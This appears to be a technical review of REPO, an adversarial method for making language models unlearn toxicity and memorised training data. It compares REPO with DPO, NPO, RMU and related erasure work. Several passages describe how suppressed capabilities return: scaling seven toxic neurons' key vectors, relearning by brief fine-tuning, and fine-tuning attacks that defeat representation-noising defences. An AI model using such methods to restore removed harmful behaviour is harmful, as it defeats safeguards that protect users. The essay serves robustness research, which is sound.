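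They also tried an objective in the style of SURE, a method several of them had developed earlier for image classifiers. Toxicity fell only to 0.375, and perplexity rose to 34.0. Ordinary training on the benign continuations, with no discriminator, did worse on both measures, with toxicity at 0.445 and perplexity at 45.8. REPO's anchor would do almost nothing alone, so the discriminator must account for nearly all of REPO's reduction in toxicity.

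The evidence for judging each token separately is more visual. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues plotted how far the hidden state at every token and layer of a sample toxic continuation had turned from its original direction. REPO's large changes were in the deeper layers and almost entirely at the toxic words. REPO lost that precision, and some of its benefit, when they averaged the states over short segments. DPO and NPO made small, diffuse changes. RMU's changes were scattered across tokens and layers, and circuit breakers altered whole layers at once.

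### Where toxicity sits in the model

To say whether edits like these remove toxicity, one needs some idea of where it comes from. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state and $g$ is a fixed function that lets large positive inputs through and mostly blocks negative ones. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the hidden state. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 of these neurons.

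Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the same direction as their toxicity probe. Some of these raised the probability of swear words, and others raised that of words such as "idiots" and "coward". Subtracting a multiple of one neuron's value vector from the last layer lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

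They then trained the model with DPO, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed. Every weight vector they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons responded less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the hidden states away from the region where those neurons respond.

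If that was right, making the neurons more sensitive should undo the effect of the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later tested how much of DPO's effect comes from the neurons most aligned with toxicity. They trained four models with DPO on the same 24,576 pairs. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxicity-aligned neurons to their activity after DPO. This reproduced just 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, including ones that push away from toxic language. So turning up seven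 neurons can be enough to bring toxicity back, even though turning such neurons down is a minor part of how DPO suppresses it.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues looked for the same pattern in REPO. Across all the toxic examples, activity changed most in the neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction and those most opposed to it. This was also true of DPO and NPO, but REPO changed the toxicity-aligned neurons considerably more. The abstract of *REPO* describes these changes as "deep, localized edits to toxicity-encoding neurons".

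That description fits the neurons' activity better than their weights. An appendix compares the key and value vectors of the 2,000 most toxicity-aligned neurons before and after unlearning. The cosine similarities are very close to 1 for all three methods, and only slightly lower for REPO than for DPO and NPO. The same observation led Lee and colleagues to say that DPO leaves the capability in place. REPO seems to suppress the toxic neurons' activity more thoroughly than DPO does, and the relearning results suggest that this helps, but the neurons may still be able to produce toxic text. Multiplying their key vectors by ten would be an obvious test, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not include it among their three kinds of attack.

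### Why toxicity was a favourable target

The paired data helped a lot in isolating toxicity. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) explain why by treating the representation of a toxic sentence as the sum of a part common to all text, a part for its subject and a toxic part. Subtracting the representation of a matching non-toxic sentence cancels most of what the two share. With only 500 pairs and GPT-2, the two strongest directions in what remained corresponded mainly to swear words and insults, while the third and fourth corresponded to disclaimers and to topics such as nations and globalisation. Toxicity thus takes up only a few directions, though they can differ from layer to layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* fits a separate direction at each layer it edits.

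Using a linear probe to shape the training text also helped the method, because the toxicity that such a probe finds easily is mostly crude words. These words are few and stand out from those around them, which suits a discriminator that judges one token at a time. The probe's role also makes the neuron evidence somewhat circular, because Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained on text shaped by one probe and used a similar one to decide which neurons count as toxic.

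Much real toxicity is harder to trace to particular words. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that toxic meaning is often contextual and may emerge only from a whole continuation, as when ordinary words add up to a slur on a group. Their own method still has to find particular tokens to work on, so it masks each token in turn and checks whether the toxicity score drops. This works when one word carries much of the offence, but masking any single word may make little difference if the offence is spread over a sentence. REPO could have the same problem, and PairToxicity is a poor dataset for testing this.

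The pairing balances topic and length, but the toxic and benign continuations still differ in at least one other way. The benign ones always follow the model's most probable choice, whereas PPLM steered the toxic ones away from it. A discriminator could therefore separate the groups partly by how predictable the text is, and REPO may have partly erased that difference. It must have erased more than predictability, though, because toxicity also fell on RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts were not generated this way.

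This success also partly addresses a worry about REPO's objective, which has no term that directly discourages the first word of a toxic continuation. Many of the challenge prompts stop in the middle of an insult. Lee and colleagues found 295 prompts in the collection for which GPT-2's next token was the same swear word. The hidden state at the end of such a prompt probably resembles the states inside a toxic continuation, which REPO trains on. A prompt with no hint of hostility would be a harder test of whether REPO discourages the first toxic word.

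### One scorer, small models and short tests

All the toxicity figures for REPO come from Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and concludes that it was never fit for the central role it came to play. It scores short texts without their context, so it responds mainly to surface features and systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge. If a model trained with REPO had only learned to express hostility in politer words, Perspective API might not have detected it.

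REPO is less independent of Perspective API than Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues suggest. Replying to a similar objection, they say REPO is independent of any particular detector because it doesn't train against Perspective API. But the probe that shaped the toxic continuations learned from comments released by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective API, the tool that scored the results. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity labels in public benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as the tool's training data.

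Jigsaw has also retrained the tool without announcing every change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) therefore advises caution when comparing scores across studies. The retraining shouldn't affect the ranking of methods within the REPO experiments, provided that all the scoring took place at about the same time. Nobody will be able to repeat the scoring after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

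Yang and colleagues used a different scorer, Detoxify, a classifier that anyone can download, with the same training pairs and challenge prompts. Human ratings would be better still, and results from an older method show how much they can change the impression given by an automatic score. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large to unlearn toxicity, using Perspective API's score as the reward. According to the same tool, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. Human raters found the new model's continuations less toxic than the original's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%, and presumably saw no difference in the rest. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and a method trained on a score has more opportunity to exploit it than REPO does, but a large fall in the automatic score may still correspond to a difference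 that readers seldom notice.

Another limitation is the size of the models. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say they chose small ones so that they could examine every layer and token, and that scaling up is conceptually straightforward. Some evidence supports this for toxicity. Yang and colleagues trained linear toxicity probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are several times the size of Gemma-2B, and all their probes were more than 91% accurate. The difference that REPO needs can therefore be detected in larger models. Whether erasing it works as well in those models, or in a model that has already had safety training, is untested.

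The relearning tests were very short. The models saw ten toxic examples three times each, which allows at most 30 updates, and those ten are about 0.04% of the toxic text used in unlearning. On GPT-2 Small, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues went up to 50 toxic examples, and REPO still did better than DPO and NPO. For the milder test on benign text, the main text reports 1,000 examples but the appendix reports 100, so it isn't clear how much fine-tuning those models withstood. Someone who wanted the toxicity back could use thousands of toxic examples, and stronger recovery tests exist. The 29% that returned on GPT-2 Medium is best read as the result of a small amount of effort, because the test doesn't show where the recovery would have stopped.

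## What follows when a discriminator can no longer tell two kinds of text apart

A discriminator's failure shows that a capability has been removed only if two inferences hold. The first is that if the discriminator trained alongside the model can't tell forget text from retain text, no other classifier could either. The second is that if no classifier can tell them apart, the model has lost whatever made the forget text objectionable. The second matters more, because if it is wrong, REPO could train perfectly and still leave the memorised data or unsafe skill in the model.

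### Matching pairs and matching populations

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues support the second inference with their informal argument that matching final states produce matching next-token probabilities. For a prompt $p$ with a toxic continuation $x_f$ and a benign one $x_r$, that argument needs

$$h_t(p, x_f) = h_t(p, x_r) \quad \text{for every prompt } p \text{ and position } t$$

They then say that REPO approximates this match by making the two kinds of state indistinguishable to a discriminator. But even an ideal discriminator that does no better than chance guarantees only

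$$P(h \mid \text{forget}) = P(h \mid \text{retain})$$

which means that each state is as common in forget text as in retain text. Matching every pair would make the populations match, but the populations can match without any of the pairs doing so. Two school classes can have the same spread of heights even if no pupil is as tall as the one at the same desk in the other room.

Suppose a model has memorised a woman's telephone number ending in 7294. At each point where the next token is a digit, let the hidden state have three coordinates, each 0 or 1. The output head uses the first two to choose the digit. It ignores the third, which is 1 in forget text and 0 in retain text.

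| First two coordinates | Next token | Retain text | Forget text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7 | "Days in a week:" | "Her number ends in" |
| 0, 0 | 2 | "Wheels on a bicycle:" | "Her number ends in 7" |
| 1, 1 | 9 | "Players in a baseball team:" | "Her number ends in 72" |
| 0, 1 | 4 | "Sides of a square:" | "Her number ends in 729" |

At first, the discriminator is always right because it can read the third coordinate. If training then sets that coordinate to 0 everywhere, each of the four remaining states occurs equally often in the two groups, so no classifier that reads a state can do better than chance. The discriminator's loss is then 0.693, the highest possible for an ideal discriminator. The anchor loss is zero because no output on retain text has changed. The model still recites the number, even though both parts of REPO's objective are at their best possible values.

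This argument is based on the training objective, not on experiments. It proves that a model can achieve a perfect training result and still have perfect recall, but not that real training would produce such a model.

### A label of one bit

The example is a case of a general limit. A label with two values carries at most one bit of information, so erasing it need not remove more than that. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the limit for an original representation $X$, a label $A$ and an erased representation $Z$ computed from $X$. If $Z$ carries no information about $A$, then

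$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once the label is known. When $X$ determines the label, this equals $H(X) - H(A)$, which is at most one bit less than everything in $X$. In the telephone example, eight equally likely states carry three bits. Erasure removes the bit for the label and leaves the two bits that determine the digit. (The paper warns that some distributions don't allow an eraser to reach the limit, so more may have to go.)

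A memorised text contains far more than one bit. A seven-digit number takes about 23 bits to specify. At a perplexity of 28, which is roughly what GPT-2 Small achieves on Wikipedia text, 100 tokens contain about 480 bits. A body of facts about pathogens would contain many more.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reach a similar result from the other direction. They treat a representation as a combination of a label and an independent remainder, and train an encoder to produce an erased version from which a decoder, given the label, can rebuild the original. They prove that if the erased version is independent of the label and the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly, the erased version still contains the whole remainder.

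They consider this ideal because they think erasure should remove the sensitive attribute and nothing else. That is the right goal for a company that wants to screen job applications without using gender. But when the attribute is whether a memorised page belongs to the forget set, removing only the attribute would leave the page's contents intact. The decoder also illustrates how little an attacker would be missing, since someone who types the opening of a memorised page already knows which set it belongs to.

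These arguments limit what erasure must remove, but gradient descent may well remove more. For memorised text, it seems likely to lower the model's confidence in the correct tokens. A model is usually very confident while reciting, and if its internal states on memorised and ordinary text match, the spread of its confidence must match too. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 will reproduce 50 tokens in a row by random sampling about 61% of the time. If matching ordinary text lowers that probability to 0.4, the chance falls to about one in $10^{20}$.

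That would be a large but incomplete practical gain. If the correct token is still the most probable at each step, a user who always takes the top choice gets the whole passage. The gain would also depend on the retain text. In the telephone example, the model loses no confidence because it is just as sure about the wheels on a bicycle.

### Why toxicity is a special case

The same reasoning is much more favourable to REPO when the target is toxicity. Matching populations of final states produce matching populations of next-token probabilities. For any set of words $S$, it follows that

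$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[P(\text{next token} \in S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[P(\text{next token} \in S)\big]$$

The anchor keeps the average probability of swearing after retain text at its original low level, so the average after forget text has to fall to that level. REPO's objective controls properties of the population, and how often a model swears is one of them. Here the forget label is also close to the behaviour itself, since a high probability of an insult is good evidence that the text is toxic.

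The equation doesn't constrain the links between particular texts and the words they lead to, and a memorised passage consists of those links. In the telephone example, the average probability of a 7 is one quarter in both groups, before and after training.

REPO's results on toxicity fit this account reasonably well. On GPT-2 Small, the average score for toxic examples fell by nearly two thirds but was still more than twice the score for benign ones. Complete matching should have brought the two scores closer, although scores for generated text are only a rough guide to averages over fixed text.

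### Whether the label has gone

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report how accurate their discriminator was at the end of training, or whether a newly trained one could have done better. This is surprising, because in their abstract they criticise earlier methods for producing models in which linear probes still find harmful directions. Research on removing personal attributes from text representations gives some reason to expect that a new discriminator would still tell the two kinds of text apart.

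Elazar and Goldberg ran the standard test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained small recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. Through gradient reversal, they also trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the author's race, gender or age. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%, and the adversary's accuracy settled close to that. They then froze each network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

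| Main task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training | Share of the above-chance accuracy that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but much less than the adversary's failure suggested. Accuracy for race in the sentiment network was even higher, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training. A likely reason the new classifier did better than the adversary is that the network only had to defeat the adversary as it was at each step, whereas the new classifier had time to learn from a network that was no longer changing.

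The tweets where removal failed, which new classifiers consistently got right, tended to contain rarer words than the tweets where the classifiers were guessing. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few training updates to lose their association with one group. This could matter for memorised data, because names, numbers and other personal details are mostly rare strings.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that the problem can arise even when the adversary does not lag behind. The paper assumes conditions that should make removal easy: the representation has separate coordinates for the unwanted concept and the main task, and a straight boundary through the concept's coordinates classifies the concept perfectly. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between the two classes will still make some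 use of the task's coordinates if they line up with the concept in the hardest cases, even though they add nothing to its accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a person's profession by compressing two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender, into a single number. The model could use the profession coordinate alone, but if gender correlates with profession in the hardest cases, mixing in some gender widens the gap between the professions. A gender classifier that reads the compressed number is right half the time with either version, so its accuracy can't be used to tell which one the model has learned. They prove that, under some further assumptions, the version containing gender also scores better on the combined adversarial objective.

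The theorem covers linear layers on top of a frozen encoder, so it doesn't apply directly to REPO, which trains a whole network against a two-layer discriminator. The accompanying experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer, without those restrictions. In one task, the model had to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "never". Adversarial training reduced the model's reliance on these words, but the remaining reliance was substantial. In two Twitter tasks, it did not significantly change reliance on gender or race. When the starting sentence-pair classifier barely relied on words such as "never", adversarial training made it rely on them more.

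The risk for unlearning is that a discriminator relies on a feature that merely accompanies the target, such as the difference in predictability between the texts in REPO's training pairs, even when the target alone would have been enough to tell the texts apart.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's test, because a network can contain information it never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had shown this with grammatical tense. They trained a model on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from the model's representations with about 83% accuracy, the same as for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the model's pretrained word vectors.

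A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. In a fair hiring system, information about gender does no harm if it goes unused. But when a developer releases a model's weights, someone else can retrain the model to use whatever information it still contains.

### Stronger ways to erase a label

The adversaries in these experiments may have been too weak. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial loss and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the recovery of race from the sentiment network fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the information completely. REPO did better with a two-layer discriminator than with a single-layer one, which suggests that discriminator strength matters but doesn't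 show how much would be enough.

Another approach, LEACE, uses no adversary and calculates the necessary change to the representations directly from a formula. It relies on the fact that a concept is perfectly hidden from linear classifiers only when the groups have the same average representation. Its guarantee against linear classifiers is exact, and there is no discriminator that could lag behind during training.

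A nonlinear classifier may still tell the two groups apart. If forget states lie at −2 and 2 and retain states at −1 and 1, both groups average zero, but distance from zero identifies the group every time. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) tested word vectors associated with men or women after applying three earlier erasure methods, which did not include LEACE. Linear classifiers recovered the gender association with only 54% to 60% accuracy, but nonlinear ones reached 92.5% to 96.2%.

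Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and moves each vector to the boundary where that classifier is undecided. It pushes the most easily classified vectors hardest and stops at the boundary. This addresses two weaknesses of ordinary gradient reversal, which pushes those vectors least and can carry vectors past the boundary. The method lowered nonlinear recovery to 69.9%, a great improvement but still well above chance.

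*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls complete nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports robustness against nonlinear classifiers, with some loss of the representation's usefulness for other tasks. It finds a better trade-off for more capable language models, whose representations separate different properties more cleanly, so the problem may become easier with scale. Simai and colleagues report still better trade-offs by penalising a statistical measure of dependence between the representation and the label instead of training an adversary. Their guarantee describes a perfect outcome, which they say training on finite data may not reach.

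These methods mainly address whether the label has been removed. They do much less to show that a capability has been removed too, because the best of them aim to preserve everything except the label. LEACE and its successors were also designed to transform representations that a finished model has already produced, so someone with a copy of the model could read the representations before they are transformed.

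### Erasure at one depth

REPO avoids that weakness by changing the model's weights, but its discriminator receives only the output of the final block. Forget and retain texts contain different words, so the first layers almost certainly represent the difference. To make the texts indistinguishable to the discriminator, the model only has to remove that difference by the final block's output, and in principle the final block alone could remove it.

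This is more serious because of how transformers pass information between tokens. When a model processes a new token, each block reads the states that the previous block computed for earlier tokens. The final block's output goes only to the output head, so erasing information from that output doesn't directly stop later tokens from using it, although the discriminator also checks those tokens' final states.

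REPO attaches its discriminator to the final block, but the adversarial gradient passes through every layer and changes earlier blocks too. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that the weights changed most in the blocks from the middle to the last, which they attribute to the discriminator's position. They note that a discriminator could be attached to any block, but they tested only the final one.

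The best evidence that depth matters comes from a different method. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model with 32 layers, hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Their loss has three terms, which make harmful answers less likely, preserve performance on harmless text, and push the representations of harmful text towards random noise at every layer. They then attacked the defended model by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers, and used a classifier to score its harmfulness from 0 to 1. To see which layers mattered, they repeated the defence with some layers frozen.

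| Frozen during the defence | Attack with 1,000 examples | Attack with 10,000 examples | Attack with 1,000 examples, doubled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

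The defence worked almost as well with the upper layers frozen, but it failed completely when the lowest layers were frozen. One figure looks wrong, because freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against the attack with 10,000 examples, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include the last layer, did not. Individual scores may therefore be unreliable, but the result for the lowest layers is the same in all three attacks.

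Rosati and colleagues also tested their loss without the noise term, so it acted only on outputs. This version mainly changed the last layers, and the attack with 10,000 examples raised harmfulness to 0.70, almost as high as with no defence. REPO is somewhere between the two versions, since it acts on hidden states but only at the top of the network. No one has run the freezing experiment on REPO.

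Rosati and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. Fine-tuning the undefended model on harmful answers made it far more harmful but did not make the probes more accurate. The attack therefore changed how the model used the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs.

The noise defence lowered the probes' accuracy, but harmful and harmless texts were still separable in a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's states. The spread among the harmful texts, however, had shrunk dramatically. A model needs the differences between harmful texts to give a specific answer, and erasing a forget label can leave them intact.

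Higher learning rates and more data can defeat the noise defence, and it failed against harmful questions from a dataset it had not trained on. Changing the early layers was necessary in these experiments, but it did not make the removal permanent. Attaching REPO's discriminator to several blocks would be a natural way to reach those layers. This might help most if memorised text depends on them, but each discriminator would still be testing for the same one-bit label.

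## Memorised training data

A discriminator needs two labelled collections. For toxicity, these were toxic text and benign text, but memorised text has no such opposite. A memorised news article differs from other news articles only in that the model saw it in training and can recite it. The developer's choice of labels would therefore determine what the model is trained to hide. The discriminator could separate forget examples from similar examples that the model never saw, or a memorised ending from a different ending to the same passage. The labels could also apply to single tokens, distinguishing tokens the model recalls from tokens it would have predicted anyway.

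### Forget examples against unseen examples

Sepahvand and colleagues used unseen examples for comparison in SURE, their method for image classifiers. They took a trained network and a set of its training images to forget. The discriminator had to tell those images from a validation set, an equal number of images from the same distribution that the network had never trained on. The objective adds two parts:

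$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} L_y\big(G_y(G_f(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f\cup D_{\text{val}}} L_d\big(G_d(\mathcal{R}(G_f(x))),\,d(x)\big)$$

$D_r$, $D_f$ and $D_{\text{val}}$ are the retain, forget and validation sets. $G_f$ is the feature extractor, $G_y$ the task head, $G_d$ the discriminator and $\mathcal{R}$ the gradient reversal layer. The label $d(x)$ is 1 for a forget image and 0 for a validation image. The first part is ordinary training on the retain set, and the second pushes the representations of forget images towards those of the unseen validation images.

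This comparison fits the classical definition of unlearning better than REPO's does. If a network had never been trained on the forget set, both sets would be unseen images from the same distribution, so no discriminator could beat chance on fresh examples. A discriminator that does beat chance has therefore detected an effect of training on the forget set.

In one experiment, Sepahvand and colleagues used a forget set of 1,000 images, 50 of which they had completely scrambled. A scrambled image shows nothing recognisable, so apart from luck, a network can label it correctly only by memorising it. They compared each unlearned network's accuracy with that of a network retrained without the forget set. SURE came closest to the retrained network on every accuracy measure, and it unlearned both the scrambled and the ordinary images.

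Another experiment swapped the labels of 1% of the training images in two classes, so that unlearning should restore the correct labels. After SURE, the network got 12% of these images wrong, compared with 30% after further training on the retain set. The L1-sparse method matched SURE, and two others had slightly lower error on these images but did worse on new ones.

Reproducing those wrong labels is about as close as a classifier comes to reciting its training data. But a label with ten possible values holds at most 3.3 bits, far less than a paragraph of text.

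Sepahvand and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which predict whether an example was in the training data. One attack trains a classifier to tell forget images from test images by the network's loss. Another trains a classifier to tell training images from test images by the network's confidence, then counts how many forget images it classifies as test images. The researchers also added a version of each attack that uses hidden representations instead of outputs.

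When the images to be forgotten were a random sample, the attacks on outputs barely worked against any method, so resisting them was weak evidence of forgetting. The attacks worked better when all the images came from one class, and in those tests SURE's results were the closest to the retrained network's. SURE also did best against the attacks on representations, but that experiment had only ten images to forget.

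SURE needed more updates than competing methods, especially for random forget sets. This fits Easley and Farquhar's suspicion that arbitrarily selected examples share no property that a discriminator could find. Deletion requests from unrelated people would produce a similarly arbitrary forget set.

### Hiding membership and preventing recitation

A language model that fully resists membership attacks may still be able to recite its training data. A membership attack tests whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data, while extraction recovers the rest of a text from its opening. A model might never recite an article but still predict its words slightly better than those of other articles from the same week, which is enough to reveal membership. It might also recite a passage even though its hidden states look like those for unseen text, because erasing a binary label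 (seen or unseen) need not remove more than one bit of information.

REPO's discriminator has a blind spot here. It receives the hidden state $h$ but not the token $x'$ that comes next in the text, so it can't check whether the model's prediction was right. Suppose the discriminator received both, and still couldn't tell forget passages from unseen ones. The model's loss on a token depends only on $h$ and $x'$, so it would follow that

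$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[-\log P(x' \mid h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}\big[-\log P(x' \mid h)\big]$$

If the discriminator also saw the next token, the model would, on average, predict the forget passages exactly as well as passages it had never seen. For example, the forget passage could be the memorised telephone number ending in 7294, and the unseen passages could be other people's numbers. A state that predicts a 7 would always come before a 7 in the memorised number, but only about a tenth of the time in the others. The discriminator could detect this difference, and the model would have to stop predicting the memorised digits to remove it. The change would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that every passage was forgotten, because the model could match the average and still reproduce a few passages perfectly.

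The unseen passages would also have to be as easy to memorise as the forget passages. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million sequences from each of six sources, including emails, books and code. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

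They then trained a classifier to predict which sequences the model would memorise, using only measurements of the text and of the model before fine-tuning, such as how unlikely the text was under the model and how much one training step lowered the model's loss. For Pythia-1.4B, the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) ranged from 0.900 to 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-memorised one.

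A discriminator could separate recited passages from randomly chosen unseen ones by how easy they were to learn, without detecting memory. The model could then defeat it by hiding that difference while the passages stayed memorised. Matching the two sets of passages on the base model's loss would remove part of the problem.

### A memorised ending against another ending

REPO's own data format suggests a closer match between the forget and retain text. The prompt would be the opening of a memorised passage, the forget continuation its real ending, and the retain continuation a different ending. For the telephone number, the forget text might be "Her number ends in 7294" and the retain text "Her number ends in 3816". Only the digits differ, and across thousands of such pairs no particular digit would mark a true number, so the discriminator's most useful signal would be whether the model recognises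 the digits it has just read.

However, REPO's anchor also covers the prompt, so it would protect part of the memorised number. The original model assigns a high probability to 7 after "Her number ends in", and the anchor would penalise any change to that probability. Training might remove the other three digits, but the model would probably keep the first.

The problem is worse for a long passage, because the prompt is also memorised text. If the prompt is the first 32 tokens of an article, the anchor preserves the model's ability to recite most of those tokens from the first few. The problem hardly mattered for toxicity, because those prompts were harmless Wikipedia sentences. A developer could limit the anchor to the retain ending, or replace the frozen copy with a model that was trained less on the article.

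If a language model writes the alternative endings, the discriminator can learn to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Swapping names and numbers avoids this problem for personal records, but a page of a novel has no equally simple substitution.

### Marking the tokens that come from memory

Both of these comparisons label every token in a memorised passage as something to forget, even the ones that any competent model would predict. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measure how much the prediction of each token owes to exposure. They run two models over the same text: the target model and a reference model that knows the language and subject but has seen less of these particular sequences. The signal for the token at position $t$ is

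$$\omega_t = \log\frac{p_t}{r_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the target model gives that token after reading the ones before it, and $r_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. Suppose the target model has memorised "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". If it gives "is" a probability of 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.93, the signal there is only 0.02. If the two models give one of the digits 0.98 and 0.10, the signal is 2.28.

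The team measured 11,833 sequences, containing 1.72 million tokens, across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The top 10% of positions held between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. Between 47% and 94% of all positions had a signal above zero, but many of these values were tiny. A developer would therefore need to set a higher threshold or weight each token by its signal.

The signal seems to track exposure. On strings planted in the training data, it identified the positions that gained most from exposure with an AUROC of 0.99. In a harder test, the signal from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models predicted which positions had gained most in the larger Pythia-6.9B with an AUROC of 0.95, while the target model's confidence alone scored 0.48, no better than guessing. On natural training text, positions with a positive signal were 7.7 times as likely as others to fall within a 20-token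 word-for-word reproduction.

Token labels of this kind could help meet REPO's requirement that the target be in particular tokens. Weighting the discriminator's loss by the signal would give the top 10% of positions 89% of the weight in the most concentrated setting. The labels would have to move back one position, because the model predicts a digit from the state at the previous token.

Digits in numbers that the model has never seen would be better retain examples than low-signal tokens from the same passage. The model is often rightly confident about low-signal tokens such as "is", so making the states before the memorised digits resemble the states before those tokens would not train the model to be less confident about the digits.

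### Steering away from recitation

The same team built a method called Gated Subspace Steering on this signal. It needs a direction $u$ that detects recitation and a direction $v$ that disrupts it. At the high-signal positions, they collect each hidden state $h_t$ and the gradient $g_t$, which gives the change in that state that would most increase the likelihood of the memorised text. They then solve

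$$\max_{u,v}\; u^\top\Big(\sum_{t} h_t g_t^\top\Big)v \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^\top C u = 1,\;\; v^\top v = 1$$

The matrix $C$ describes the typical hidden states at low-signal positions, and the constraint on $u$ stops the detector from responding strongly everywhere. A singular value decomposition gives the solution directly, so the method needs no training loop. During generation, the method corrects a state $h$ to $h - \beta(u^\top h)v$ only when $|u^\top h|$ exceeds a threshold, where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

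The table shows results with the ordinary gate, which acts on each position separately. The Pythia results come from a variant that finds the directions slightly differently. The last column is perplexity (lower is better) for Pythia and apparently for the healthcare text. For the personal records, it appears to be a task score (higher is better).

| Model and text | Reproduction before | Reproduction after | Utility measure, before and after |
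|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, pretraining text | 0.529 | 0.069 | 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pretraining text | 0.893 | 0.070 | 19.5 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, healthcare text | 0.913 | 0.027 | 1.09 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records, 3 copies | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records, 8 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.47 |

The method nearly stopped recitation in four of the five cases, but it often did a lot of damage. It left most of the personal records intact when the training data contained eight copies of each. A stricter gate, which requires two detections in a row, did less damage but suppressed less recitation. With that gate, reproduction of the healthcare text fell only to 0.600, and the model always reproduced the records that had eight copies.

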